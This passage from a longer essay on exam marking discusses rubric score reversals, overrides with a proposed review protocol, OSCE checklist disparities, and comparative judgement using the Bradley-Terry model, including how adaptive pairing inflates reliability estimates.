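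Few rubrics are likely to pass such a strict test. When one fails, the examiners still have to work out whether it lacks a criterion, includes one that hardly matters, or combines the scores badly. They also have to agree on which works are outstanding and, as Sadler acknowledges, there is no independent way to verify that judgement.

### When the sum looks wrong

Suppose a history examiner marks two essays on the causes of a revolt, with 20 marks for each of five criteria.

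| Criterion | Essay A | Essay B |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | 20 | 18 |
| Evidence | 18 | 18 |
| Structure | 14 | 18 |
| Style | 16 | 18 |
| Referencing | 12 | 18 |
| Total | 80 | 90 |

Essay B is a competent survey of what historians already think. Essay A shows that both standard explanations depend on a letter that historians have misdated. The examiner has no doubt that A is better, so B's higher total is a score reversal. Adding a sixth criterion for originality, with 20 marks for A and 8 for B, would put A ahead by 100 to 98. But the next outstanding essay may be outstanding for a reason that none of the six criteria covers.

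The examiner can accept the sum and give A the lower mark. According to Sadler, however, academics generally trust their overall judgement more than the total, and many alter the criterion scores until the two agree. To put A ahead here, the examiner needs 11 more marks, and could raise structure from 14 to 19, style from 16 to 19 and referencing from 12 to 15. The essays are then in the right order, but the student gets misleading feedback, and anyone who reviews the marks later will think the rubric worked. Sadler found academics reluctant to discuss this practice with students or colleagues, and cites a study of school English teachers who trusted their overall judgement but regarded doing so as "transgressive".

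The remaining option is to leave the criterion scores unchanged and openly record a different final mark, with a reason. Some mark schemes allow this on a small scale. The *Further mathematics paper 2 SL markscheme* has "discretionary marks" for the rare occasions when it doesn't cover a candidate's work. The examiner labels the mark with a (d) and explains the decision in a brief note beside it.

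### What exam boards allow

Exam boards more often keep the criteria fixed and accept unexpected ways of meeting them. In the *AS English Language Paper 2 Language varieties Mark scheme* (2022) from AQA, an English exam board, each level for knowledge of language issues has a general description and a list of things students might write. AQA tells examiners that this list is neither exhaustive nor required, and that they should also reward unlisted things of similar quality. For a question on regional varieties of English, the top level describes "an individual overview of issues", which a student can reach with an overview the board hadn't thought of.

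The same instructions partly undo this. AQA tells examiners to give the highest mark in a level to an answer that contains a lot of the listed content, and a lower mark to one that contains only some. The top level has four marks, so an original answer with only some of the listed content could lose up to three of them.

In mathematics, the equivalent rule is that a valid method earns full credit even if the mark scheme doesn't show it. OCR says its examiners always apply this rule, and tells them to consult their team leader if in doubt. SQA, Scotland's school exam body until Qualifications Scotland replaced it, wrote its marking instructions in two sections. The "illustrative scheme" covers methods markers commonly see, and the "generic scheme" explains why each mark is awarded. Markers use the generic scheme only for a method the illustrative one doesn't cover. This is a good design because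 a marker who knows what a mark is for can recognise another way of earning it. Such rules guard against score reversals but don't raise the maximum score.

If an answer is too unusual for the marker to judge, a senior examiner can decide. AQA requires examiners to refer any unusual answer that didn't come up in their training for that paper. Under Qualifications Scotland's *National Qualifications* (2026), a marker who has serious doubt about a mark still marks the script, enters a provisional mark (even if it is zero), fills in a referral form and sends the form and script to the principal assessor for the subject. Having one person decide these cases makes similar answers more likely to get similar marks. But referral depends on the marker having doubts, so a marker who confidently mistakes a clever step for an error will deduct the marks without referring the script.

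### Using disagreements to find faulty stations

An examiner's overall judgement can be useful even if it doesn't change anyone's mark. Pell, Homer and Fuller (2015), in *Investigating disparity between global grades and checklist scores in OSCEs*, used it to find stations that needed review. Examiners at their British medical school give each student an overall grade of clear fail, borderline or one of three passing grades, but the checklist score decides whether the student passes the station.

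At one station with 230 students, 26 passed on the checklist although the examiner had not given them a clear pass or better. Another 9 got at least a clear pass from the examiner but failed on the checklist. Pell and colleagues combine these numbers into a single measure:

PM = (b − c)² / (M × N)

Here b and c are the two kinds of disagreement, N is the number of students, and M is the share of disagreements the school considers tolerable, which they set at 10%. For this station, PM is 17² / (0.1 × 230), or 12.6. They suggest investigating any station with a PM of 4 or more. Over four years, about 15–20% of their stations had a substantial disparity between checklist scores and grades, a very uneven split between passes and fails among borderline students, or both. Some of these stations had looked acceptable on the usual statistics.

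The measure has two weaknesses for anyone looking for overlooked merit. Disagreements in opposite directions cancel out, so a station with 20 of each kind would have a PM of 0 although 40 students were affected. The measure also counts a borderline grade as disagreeing with a checklist pass. All 26 students in the larger group had borderline grades rather than clear fails, so their examiners hadn't really contradicted the checklist.

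The 9 students in the smaller group may have done something well that their examiners noticed but the checklist left out. At another station, 25 students were in this position and only 8 in the opposite one. Pell and colleagues concluded that the examiners there were almost certainly judging different qualities from those on the checklist. Someone would have to watch the consultations to find out whether the qualities the examiners judged were better ones.

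Because the method compares passes and fails, it can't detect a problem that affects only the best students. A school could adapt it by counting the students whom examiners rated exemplary but whose scores fell short of a distinction, and those who scored a distinction but weren't rated exemplary. This count would probably have shown a problem with the psychiatry stations in the 1999 study by Hodges and colleagues.

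### The case against overrides

An examiner who can overrule a rubric for a good reason can also do so out of bias. Sadler lists several biases that researchers have documented in overall judgements since the 1920s. Examiners may give a higher mark to a student they know to be hard-working (a halo effect), or treat students differently because of their ethnicity or gender. They may mark an average essay down because it follows several excellent ones. Some become steadily more lenient or more severe as they work through a large pile.

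Sadler replies that scoring each criterion separately also depends on judgement, and is probably open to some of the same biases. The Stanford evaluations support this, since raters often gave a resident the same score for everything. Adding up scores on several criteria reduces random error, because scores that are too high offset others that are too low. It does much less to correct a halo effect, which raises all the scores together.

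An examiner may also be impressed by a quality that is missing from the rubric and deserves no credit. McGrath and Donaghue (2025), in *Tacit Knowledge and a Mysterious Code*, collected 50 rubrics from one British university and found that only 19 had a separate criterion for academic writing. They cite research showing that the quality of the writing influences assessors anyway. An examiner who feels that an essay is better than its score may just be responding to fluent prose.

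But the same study gives reasons not to trust the rubrics. In one postgraduate rubric, the description for marks of 60 to 69 included reconciling contradictions in the literature, while the description for 70 and above did not. McGrath and Donaghue thought the lower band's task was probably harder. Examiners who apply such a rubric to the letter could give the better essay the lower mark.

A more general objection comes from research on expert judgement. In some settings, a simple formula has matched or outperformed experts, and in some, weighting its factors equally made little difference. Sadler replies that researchers could check those formulas against an independent result, such as a later economic figure or a scan, whereas no such check exists for the quality of an essay. This is fair, but it also means nobody can show that overruling the rubric makes essay marks more accurate.

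Overrides also seem to break the promise made to candidates. The candidate who wrote Essay B may have spent days on referencing because it was worth a fifth of the marks, and could fairly resent losing to an essay with careless footnotes. Raising A's mark takes nothing from B if there is no limit on the number of high marks, but it does if the two are competing for one prize. The best answer is to announce before the exam that examiners may reward exceptional qualities outside the rubric. Candidates still won't know what those qualities are, but they will know that taking a risk could be rewarded.

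An override must also be defensible on appeal. For AS and A levels in England, the exam regulator Ofqual's *GCE Qualification Level Guidance* allows a mark to be changed only if it was unreasonable given the student's work, the criteria and the board's procedures. Two trained examiners can reasonably give different marks for the same answer, and reviewers should not replace one such mark with the other. But Ofqual also says that examiners can only make judgements in line with the mark scheme, so an override with no basis in the scheme would be hard to defend. If the scheme allows overrides, using one is a matter of academic judgement, which a reviewer can reverse only if it was unreasonable. A written reason offers some protection, because Ofqual's examples of unreasonable marking include a mark for which the examiner seems to have had no rationale.

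### Failures that excellence cannot offset

Rewarding one exceptional quality could let a brilliant candidate get away with a serious failure, but adding up scores already allows this to some extent. Suppose an OSCE has twelve stations marked out of 30, each with a cut score of 16, so a candidate needs 192 in total. A candidate who scores 28 at five stations and 8 at the other seven gets 196 and passes, despite failing most of the stations.

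Many medical schools prevent this with a conjunctive standard, under which a candidate has to meet several requirements at once, usually the total cut score and a minimum number of stations passed. Homer and Russell (2021), in *Conjunctive standards in OSCEs*, object to fixing that minimum in advance, for instance at 11 out of 16, because some exams are harder than others. One of their alternatives is to plot the number of stations each candidate passed against the candidate's total score, fit a straight line, and read off the number of stations at the total cut score. In their illustration this gives 10 stations.

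Counting passed stations is less reliable than adding up scores, because a bare pass and a superb performance count the same. Requiring a pass in one particular station is worse, since a single station is too unreliable to decide the whole exam. Homer and Russell found little research on whether these standards improve decisions. They cite a 1996 study in which expert judges strongly opposed letting candidates offset any failure in high-stakes clinical exams, but this is evidence of what experts prefer and doesn't show that patients are safer. Homer and Russell suspect that examiners like the extra requirement partly because they don't trust checklists to reflect a poor performance.

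A conjunctive standard makes more sense for passing than for a distinction. If a distinction required at least 15 out of 20 on every criterion, Essay A would miss it because of its structure and referencing. Sadler also describes the opposite, a disjunctive rule, under which a high enough level on one criterion is sufficient. An upward override is a disjunctive rule whose criterion nobody has named beforehand.

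Examiners can combine overall judgement with a rubric by letting one exceptional quality earn a distinction, as long as the candidate has met every minimum requirement. A doctor who reasons brilliantly but prescribes penicillin to a patient who has just mentioned a penicillin allergy should not get the distinction. That prescription is a specific event that a second examiner can confirm from a recording, unlike a low score at one station. Examiners should define such failures by the harm they could cause, because defining them as missed steps may disqualify experienced doctors for skipping irrelevant questions.

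### A protocol for overrides

The following protocol combines steps that exam boards already use with safeguards against the problems above. As a whole it is untested.

1. Before the exam, the board tells candidates that examiners may raise a mark for exceptional merit that the rubric doesn't cover. It also lists the serious failures that rule this out.
2. Any examiner may propose an override, but must first score the work on the rubric as it stands and record the total as a provisional mark. A large gap between the total and a separate global rating also triggers a review. Candidates can't request one, because those who asked would have an advantage over those who didn't.
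3. The override can only raise the mark.
4. The examiner writes a short reason that names the quality, points to where it appears in the work, and explains why it belongs to what the exam is meant to measure. The examiner also confirms that no existing criterion covers it. "Brilliant" is not a sufficient reason, but "shows that both standard explanations rest on a misdated letter" is.
5. A second reader, who knows the subject well and has no personal interest in the result, judges the work without seeing the provisional mark or the reason. The board mixes it with several others that had similar totals, so that the reader can't tell which one prompted the review. It also removes the candidate's name where possible.
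6. If the second reader also places the work clearly above the others and then accepts the written reason, the board raises the mark. If not, a senior examiner decides and explains the decision in writing.
7. The board keeps both marks on record and checks whether other candidates showed the same quality.

Under the third rule, a polished but empty essay keeps its 90. This is a drawback, since the second part of Sadler's test is meant to identify such essays. But the candidate did what the board had promised to reward, so it is fairer to let the mark stand and correct the rubric for the next exam. If the essay doesn't answer the question at all, the board can withhold the marks, provided that it had listed answering the question as a minimum requirement.

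The fifth rule is the most expensive, but it is the main protection against one examiner's enthusiasm. It won't help if the second reader shares the first one's biases, so the board should also count which examiners propose overrides and which candidates benefit. If candidates from well-known schools get most of them, the board should find out why. The fourth rule needs some flexibility for qualities that are hard to put into words. The examiner could point to the passage and compare it with a published exemplar of top-band work.

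After the exam, the rubric's writers review the overrides, the referrals and the examiners' reports. OCR already invites examiners to include constructive criticism of the mark scheme in their reports. If the same quality keeps appearing and examiners can describe it, the writers add a criterion or reword an existing one. If it has appeared only once, they keep the work as an exemplar, because a criterion based on one essay would mostly encourage imitations.

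The writers then score the stored works with the draft rubric. Essay A should now score higher than Essay B, and the polished but empty essays should score lower than before. Examiners will still need the override for qualities that nobody has seen yet. But if they use it on more than a handful of scripts in each exam, the board should rewrite the rubric instead of approving more exceptions.

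## Ranking performances by comparing them in pairs

In comparative judgement, examiners repeatedly choose the better of two essays, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale of quality. An examiner who is sure that Essay A is better than Essay B can record that judgement without an override. Nobody has to list beforehand what could make an essay good, and the scale has no top mark.

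The method goes back to the American psychologist Louis Thurstone, who published a "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. He applied it to perceptions, such as the loudness of tones, and to values and attitudes. The theory assumes that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone judges it. People therefore nearly always agree about two objects that are far apart in quality, but often disagree about two that are close. The share of people who prefer one object to the other shows how far apart the two are.

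Alastair Pollitt of Cambridge Assessment began exploring the method for school examinations in the late 1990s, according to *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021). His main argument for it was that it cancels out differences in severity. A lenient examiner may consider two essays thorough when a strict examiner considers neither thorough, but they can still agree on which is more thorough. Differences in taste remain, because an examiner who values style may choose one essay while an examiner who values evidence chooses the other.

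Kimbell's team at Goldsmiths, University of London, tried the method on 20 paper portfolios of design work. Six judges compared 40 pairs each. Their ranking correlated at 0.89 with an earlier one, but they often had to wait for a portfolio that another judge was reading. The method only became practical for larger numbers once the team put the portfolios online.

### From decisions to a scale

Most researchers analyse the decisions with the Bradley-Terry model, which takes its name from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. It gives each script (a candidate's essay or other work) a quality λ, measured in logits. The probability that an examiner prefers script i to script j is

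P = e^(λi − λj) / (1 + e^(λi − λj))

This is the Rasch model with a second script in place of the test item. It has many uses outside schools, from sports results to consumer research. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026) note in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* that paired comparison has also become central to evaluating AI language models.

Suppose examiners prefer A to B three times out of four. The odds are 3 to 1, so A is better than B by ln 3, or about 1.10 logits. If they also prefer B to C three times out of four, A is better than C by 2.20 logits. The model predicts that they would prefer A to C nine times out of ten, even if nobody has compared the two. Examiners therefore need to judge only a fraction of the possible pairs. In a later Goldsmiths trial with about 350 portfolios, 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons, less than 6% of the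 61,075 possible pairs.

Walland and Benton (2026), in *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking*, used the method on GCSE English essays. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose the pairs. Walland and Benton's software paired 150 essays at random, so that each appeared in about 20 pairs. A chain of comparisons has to connect every essay to every other, or the model can't place them all on one scale.
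2. Collect the decisions. Fifteen experienced examiners judged 100 pairs each, taking about 3.65 minutes per pair. They chose the better essay as a whole, with the exam's objectives in mind, and could not declare a tie.
3. Fit the model. The software looks for the set of qualities at which each essay's expected number of wins equals its actual number.
4. Check judges and scripts for misfit, which means decisions that the fitted model makes very unlikely.
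5. Anchor the scale to work whose standard is already known.

For the fourth step, suppose the fitted model gives A a 90% chance of beating B. The software takes the difference between the result (1 if A wins, 0 if not) and 0.9, squares it, and divides by 0.9 × 0.1. That gives 0.11 if the judge chooses A and 9 if the judge chooses B. A judge's average over many decisions should be about 1, and a judge with a much higher average often goes against a clear consensus.

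Walland and Benton removed one of their 15 examiners for this reason. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (Hamilton and Tawn, 2024) describes an earlier study in which researchers excluded a judge who disagreed with the others and spent an average of one second on each decision. But a judge who is the only one to recognise a brilliant essay will also fit badly, and the statistic can't distinguish the two. Judges who decide quickly don't always fit badly, either. Among the examiners Walland and Benton kept, the median time per pair ranged from 38 seconds to nearly six and a half minutes.

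The same calculation, applied to a script, shows whether judges disagree about it. Walland and Benton kept the essays that judges disagreed about, because every candidate needs a mark and removing those essays made little difference. An exam board looking for overlooked merit should probably reread such essays, because work that breaks the usual form is likely to divide examiners.

The model estimates only the differences between scripts, so adding 5 to every λ would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A script's value therefore doesn't show whether it deserves to pass. To determine that, examiners can include anchor scripts that were marked in an earlier exam. If an anchor that received 14 marks out of 20 comes out at −0.5 logits and one that received 18 comes out at 1.5, each logit corresponds to two marks. (A real exam would need more than two anchors.) A script at 2.5 logits then gets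 20 marks. One at 3.5 logits should get 22, but the board can't award more than 20. Converting the scale into ordinary marks therefore brings back the ceiling, unless the board also reports the candidate's rank or position in logits.

### The unbeaten script

A script that wins all its comparisons has no finite estimate on the logit scale, just like a perfect paper in the Rasch model. This happens regularly when scripts appear in only 10 or 20 pairs. Hamilton and Tawn report that in one study of 150 essays, eight won or lost every comparison.

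Software usually deals with this by adjusting the results slightly. One method gives every script an extra half a win and half a loss against an imaginary script of average quality. The effect is easiest to see if all the real opponents are also average, with a quality fixed at zero. A script with w wins from n comparisons then gets an estimate of

ln((w + 0.5) / (n − w + 0.5))

A script that wins 10 comparisons out of 10 gets an estimate of ln 21, or 3.04 logits, and one that wins 20 out of 20 gets ln 41, or 3.71. The second script may be no better, since both won every time, but its estimate is higher because examiners compared it more often. A script that wins 19 out of 20 gets 2.56, which puts it below the script that won 10 out of 10, although a single defeat in 20 is weak evidence that it is worse.

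The ten extra wins against average opponents have also barely made the estimate more precise. The standard error is about 1.4 logits for both unbeaten scripts.

The best script's estimated lead over the rest depends as much on the size of the adjustment as on the number of comparisons. Hamilton and Tawn used a quarter of a win and a quarter of a loss in their own tests. With that adjustment, 10 wins from 10 give 3.71 logits, the same as 20 from 20 gave before. The software behind No More Marking, a platform that many researchers use, by default counts an unbeaten script as having won 0.3 fewer times than it did, so 10 wins from 10 give 3.48 logits.

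To measure the best scripts properly, examiners have to compare them with others that might be judged better. Random pairing produces few such comparisons. If each of 150 scripts appears in 20 random pairs, any two have only about a 13% chance of being compared. If one essay is far better than all the others, examiners can rank it first but can't measure how much better it is without bringing in stronger work from outside the exam, such as essays by professional writers.

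### Why adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Adaptive comparative judgement uses earlier results to pair scripts of similar quality. In the Goldsmiths version, which Kimbell describes, judging took place in rounds, and each portfolio was compared at least once per round. The first round paired portfolios at random. The next three followed the Swiss system from chess tournaments, in which players meet opponents with the same number of points. From then on, the software re-estimated every portfolio's quality after each round and searched for pairs about 0.67 logits apart.

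The information from a comparison is P(1 − P), where P is the probability that the stronger portfolio wins. This is the same formula as for a test item. A pair in which the stronger portfolio wins about two times in three therefore still provides about 90% as much information as an evenly matched pair, and judges find the choice easier.

The usual measure of success is the scale separation reliability (SSR), the estimated share of variation in the scores that is not measurement error:

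SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD²

SD is the standard deviation of the scripts' estimated qualities, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. The Goldsmiths portfolios had an SSR of 0.95 after 17 rounds, and Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012), in *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, reported 0.97 for geography essays. The reliability of ordinary essay marking is seldom close to these figures.

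Adaptive pairing can inflate reliability estimates. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that it can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above 0.8 from random data, in which there is no quality to measure.

For example, if 16 identical essays are paired under the Swiss system and a coin toss decides every comparison, eight essays win in the first round, four of those win again in the second, two in the third and one in the fourth. In the fourth round, that essay beats another that had also won its first three comparisons, so the model treats the result as a victory over a strong opponent and places the winner higher still. With random pairing, an essay can also win four times by luck, but mostly against opponents with mixed records.

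Adaptive pairing thus stretches the scale, and the formula counts the extra spread as real differences in quality. If the MSE is 0.5, stretching the SD from 1.5 to 3 logits raises the SSR from 0.78 to 0.94, even though the essays are ranked no more accurately. The effects of chance average out over enough comparisons, but adaptive pairing is meant to work with few.

Pollitt objected that the simulations didn't represent real judging. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, therefore tested the method with GCSE examiners and 150 English essays. According to Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, these were diary entries or blog posts of about 500 words. One group judged adaptive pairs and another judged random pairs, each making about 14 comparisons per essay.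 Examiners from the first group also judged every possible pairing of 20 of the essays. In this all-play-all design, the pairings can't depend on earlier results, so the judgements show how far apart the essays really are.

In the final version of the study, adaptive pairing gave an SSR of 0.97. Using the all-play-all to correct the stretched scale reduced this to 0.84, compared with 0.72 for random pairing. Part of the gain from adaptive pairing may therefore have been real. But different examiners judged the adaptive and random pairs, and the ranking from random pairs correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for another essay.

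Hamilton and Tawn reanalysed these data with several adjustments for unbeaten scripts. The table shows the standard deviation of the essays' estimated qualities in logits. The last column combines all the comparisons, about 31 per essay, and is the best guide to the true spread.

| Adjustment | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.60 | – | 1.52 |
| Software default of 0.3 | 3.76 | 1.56 | 1.45 |
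| A quarter of a win and a loss against an average script | 2.59 | 1.56 | 1.43 |
| 0.3 of a win and a loss, shared among all other scripts | 1.91 | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 of a win and a loss, shared among all other scripts | 1.43 | 1.15 | 1.24 |

The software's default adjustment works well for random pairs but leaves most of the stretching in the adaptive data. The strongest adjustment brings the adaptive scale back to a plausible width but probably shrinks the random one too much. Hamilton and Tawn prefer to simulate the whole exam again, starting from the estimated qualities and using the same pairing rule, and then subtract the average amount by which the simulated estimates overshoot. In their own simulations, this removed nearly all the bias. However, it requires the exact pairing rule, which wasn't available for Vitello and Bramley's study.

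### The software makers' response

Digital Assess, the company that ran the Goldsmiths software, had meanwhile found the problem independently. It had two teams of judges rank the same essays for the International Baccalaureate, an international school diploma. The SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. In two earlier studies of mathematics work with the same software, the corresponding correlations were 0.86 and 0.87. Inflation may not explain the whole difference, since judges may also have agreed less about essays than about mathematics.

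Kimbell reports that in 2018 the company's researchers Rangel-Smith and Lynch simulated sessions with 100 scripts and confirmed that the SSR was too high in early rounds, especially when judges could not easily tell the scripts apart. They recommended pairing scripts at least 1.5 to 2.5 logits apart instead of 0.67. They also advised against trusting the SSR before 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. RM Education, which later bought the software and now sells it as RM Compare, adopted these recommendations. No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

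Bramley told Kimbell that 15 rounds and a gap of 1.5 logits seemed sensible, but asked, "is adaptivity worth it?" For most scripts it probably isn't. If the scripts' qualities are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1.9 logits, which Bramley considered realistic, random pairs provide on average about 50% of the maximum information. Pairs 1.5 logits apart provide 60%, and pairs 2.5 logits apart only 28%.

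Random pairs are less informative about the best scripts, because these nearly always win. For a script two standard deviations above the average, random pairs provide an average of only about 20% of the maximum information. One comparison with an opponent 1.5 logits away provides about as much information as three random ones. Examiners who care most about the top scripts therefore have more reason than others to choose the pairs deliberately, provided that they don't take the resulting scale separation reliability (SSR) at face value.

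Jayasinghe and colleagues, one of whom works for No More Marking, try to make adaptive pairing safer. Their model starts from an assumption about how quality varies and keeps a range of plausible values for each script, which also prevents infinite estimates. It chooses the pairs whose results are likely to improve the ranking most. They also propose replacing the SSR with a measure that compares the spread of the scripts with the remaining uncertainty. In simulations, this measure rose as the ranking became more accurate. But simulated judges all follow the model's rules, so the method still needs trials with real examiners.

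### How many comparisons each script needs

Three sets of researchers have recommended a number of comparisons per script, but their figures are easy to misread because researchers count comparisons in two ways. Every decision involves two scripts, so if judges make 1,000 decisions about 100 scripts, each script appears in 20 pairs. Some researchers would call this 10 comparisons per script and others 20. The table gives the number of pairs in which each script appears.

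| Recommendation | Appearances per script | Decisions for 1,000 scripts | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verhavert and colleagues, 2019 | 10–14 | 5,000–7,000 | An SSR of 0.70 |
| Verhavert and colleagues, 2019 | 26–37 | 13,000–18,500 | An SSR of 0.90 |
| Kinnear and colleagues, 2025 | 20 | 10,000 | An SSR of at least 0.80 |
| Crompvoets and colleagues, 2022 | 41 | 20,500 | An SSR close to the true reliability |

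Verhavert and colleagues based their figures on 49 real assessments, none of which used adaptive pairing. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected 101 datasets on subjects ranging from school essays to cold-brew coffee. They too found that the number of comparisons per script was the best predictor of reliability. To see what a given SSR means in practice, they split the judges of each non-adaptive dataset into two random groups, built a scale from each group's decisions, and correlated the two scales. In 32 of the 35 datasets where the SSR for one group was above 0.8, the correlation was above 0.7. They therefore recommend aiming for an SSR of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7.

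In *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022) asked how many comparisons it takes before the SSR can be trusted. They simulated the judging, so they knew the true reliability. With 41 appearances per script, the SSR was no more than 0.10 below the true reliability in 95% of simulations. That figure is based on cautiously chosen conditions, with only 20 scripts of fairly similar quality. Reducing the margin to 0.05 took 72 appearances, and reducing it to 0.01 took more than 200.

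The recommendations therefore conflict less than they seem to. A ranking based on 20 appearances may be good, but examiners can't be sure from the SSR alone. A teacher who wants a rough order for a class discussion could manage with 10 to 14 appearances. An exam board that publishes a reliability figure has more reason to follow Crompvoets and colleagues, or to check its figure with a second team of judges.

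Misreading the recommended number of comparisons can halve the evidence collected. Kinnear and colleagues write in their summary that ten comparisons per script are generally enough. They mean ten decisions collected per script, which gives 20 appearances because each decision involves two scripts. RM Compare's customer guide, *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*, appears to interpret this as ten appearances. It advises customers to start with about ten comparisons per item and add more if the SSR hasn't reached 0.8.

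This is risky with adaptive pairing, because an inflated SSR could cause judging to stop too soon. Kinnear and colleagues based their recommendation on non-adaptive sessions. Among datasets with at most about 50 appearances per script, they found an average SSR of 0.92 with adaptive pairing and 0.85 without. Ten rounds is also fewer than the 12 to 15 that Rangel-Smith and Lynch considered necessary before trusting the SSR.

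All these recommendations concern the whole set of scripts. The SSR uses the average squared error, so it can be high while the few best scripts have errors of more than a logit. A board choosing a prizewinner needs to check the standard errors of the leading scripts and whether examiners have compared those scripts with one another.

### The cost compared with marking

Walland and Benton compared the time and quality of four ways to assess GCSE English essays. One was ordinary analytic marking, in which one examiner gives detailed marks for content and organisation, and for technical accuracy. Another was rank ordering, in which examiners sort packs of ten essays from best to worst. In a new method, levels-only marking, examiners use the ordinary level descriptions to choose a level, from 0 to 6 for content and organisation and from 0 to 4 for accuracy. They don't choose a mark within the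 level, which Macinska and Benton had found to add little information. This cut the time per essay from 8.92 minutes to 3.13, so several examiners could mark each essay and the board could average their scores.

The last column of the table shows how well the results correlated with the same pupils' marks for a similar essay in another paper.

| Method | Hours for 1,000 essays | Reliability | Correlation with another essay |
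|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic marking, one examiner | 149 | 0.50–0.73 (earlier studies) | 0.60–0.64 |
| Pairs, 4 appearances per essay | 122 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Pairs, 10 appearances per essay | 304 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Pairs, about 19 appearances per essay | 568 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Rank ordering, 3 packs per essay | 153 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| Levels-only, 2 examiners | 104 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Levels-only, 3 examiners | 157 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

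Levels-only marking by three examiners took about as long as ordinary marking by one. Comparing essays in pairs took about twice as long when each essay appeared in ten pairs. In the time needed for ordinary marking, each essay could appear in only about five pairs, too few for a reliable ranking.

Walland and Benton warn that the reliabilities for pairs and rank ordering "are not statistically comparable" with those for the other two methods. Each method has its own scale, and some of the difference may come from how far that scale stretches the scores at the top and bottom. The figures for analytic marking come from other studies. The figures of 0.84 and 0.75 therefore do not show that levels-only marking is more reliable than judging pairs.

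The correlations are a fairer comparison. Levels-only marking by three examiners and paired comparison with about 19 appearances per essay both did significantly better than ordinary marking. The new methods did not differ significantly from each other, partly because each used different essays. Rank ordering also seems to have had an unlucky sample, since the ordinary marks for its essays had the lowest correlation of the three sets.

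The hours don't include training or checking examiners, which may take less time for comparing pairs than for a detailed mark scheme. The study also covered only one kind of essay, and examiners worked under less pressure than in a real exam. Even so, a board that wants better marking for everyone at the same cost has good reason to try levels-only marking first.

However, levels-only marking has a ceiling. An essay can get at most 10, and two essays that all three examiners place in the highest levels will tie. Walland and Benton didn't report how well each method separated the best essays, so their results don't show which is better for awarding distinctions or prizes.

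A board could combine levels-based marking with comparative judgement. Levels-only marking of 1,000 essays by three examiners takes 157 hours. Judging every possible pairing of the best 20 would take 190 decisions, just under 12 hours more, and would compare each of those essays with 19 other strong ones. If the board calculates the final ranking from these new decisions alone, earlier results can't inflate it, because every essay is compared with every other. The board should also include any essay that an examiner thought exceptional but couldn't place in the highest levels. Otherwise the level descriptions would exclude the work that comparative judgement is supposed to recognise. Nobody seems to have tested this combination, but it takes little enough extra time to try alongside an existing exam.

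### Reasons, feedback and appeals

In the Goldsmiths trial, several judges were glad to be free of mark schemes. One complained of having to mark excellent design work that "does not meet the exam board's criteria". Another liked that many people judged each portfolio, so a single mistake would hardly affect the result. Most of the judges were teachers from the schools in the trial and knew the project well, so they may have been more enthusiastic than other examiners would be.

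The same freedom leaves candidates with little explanation. Walland and Benton told their examiners that they could rely on gut instinct and didn't need to justify their decisions. A candidate who comes 40th out of 150 learns nothing about what to improve. The board can't easily check what influenced the examiners either. Walland and Benton mention a concern that neat handwriting may be one factor. Under an analytic rubric, candidates can see which criteria they lost marks on, although examiners sometimes adjust those marks to fit an overall impression.

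Boards can recover some of this information. The Goldsmiths software let judges write notes on each portfolio that could serve as feedback. Researchers have also tried asking judges to compare work separately on each learning outcome. This gives candidates a profile of strengths and weaknesses, but it brings back a fixed list of criteria. Teachers have had pupils act as judges, so that they learn what good work looks like by arguing about examples. Judging may well teach pupils more than a mark would, but it doesn't explain an individual exam result.

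Appeals are harder still, because a comparative judgement score does not come from a single examiner and has no criterion-by-criterion record to review. A reviewer could look at individual decisions, but Ofqual's test for changing a mark requires showing that the judgement was unreasonable, which is hard to do for a preference between two good essays.

Overturning one decision usually changes a script's estimate only slightly, but the effect is larger for scripts that win nearly every comparison. Against average opponents, with the half-win and half-loss adjustment, going from 10 wins out of 20 to 11 raises the estimate by 0.19 logits, while going from 19 to 20 raises it by 1.15. A single careless decision can therefore matter about six times as much to an outstanding candidate as to an average one. Overturning a decision also affects the other script in the pair and, through it, the rest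 of the scale, so one candidate's successful appeal can lower another's position.

In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) point out that the method is increasingly used in high-stakes testing despite relatively little research. When results decide a place or a prize, a board could at least require a short written reason for every decision among the leading scripts. Comparing each pair of 20 finalists once would produce 190 reasons, which is manageable, and each finalist could read the 19 about their own work.

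## Choosing judges when the candidate may know more than they do

Comparative judgement has no top mark and no list of criteria, so its results are only as good as the judges' ability to tell which work is better. That becomes a problem when the best candidates know more than the judges. *Pseudoexpertise* describes an early version of this problem in Plato's *Charmides*, where only a real doctor can unmask a fake one. If that were always true, judges couldn't assess candidates more expert than themselves.

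Yet people often recognise quality that they could not have produced. A mathematician who would never have thought of Boreico's substitution can still check it, because each step uses only school algebra. The judge needs a way of checking the work that is easier than doing it. Such a check usually exists for proofs and computer programs. Judges of history essays and medical consultations mostly lack one, so they have to rely on their own idea of good work.

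Judges who know less than the candidate may notice how two essays differ but prefer the one closer to what they would have written. Or they may miss the difference and choose more or less at random. Suppose 20 judges compare Essay A with Essay B, and A is better. If the judges miss the difference, about ten will choose each essay, and the exam board will at least know that it has no clear winner. If they prefer the more familiar essay, 18 might choose B, and the board will confidently announce the wrong winner. Adding more judges with the same preference would only make that result look more certain.

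### Recognising better work than one's own

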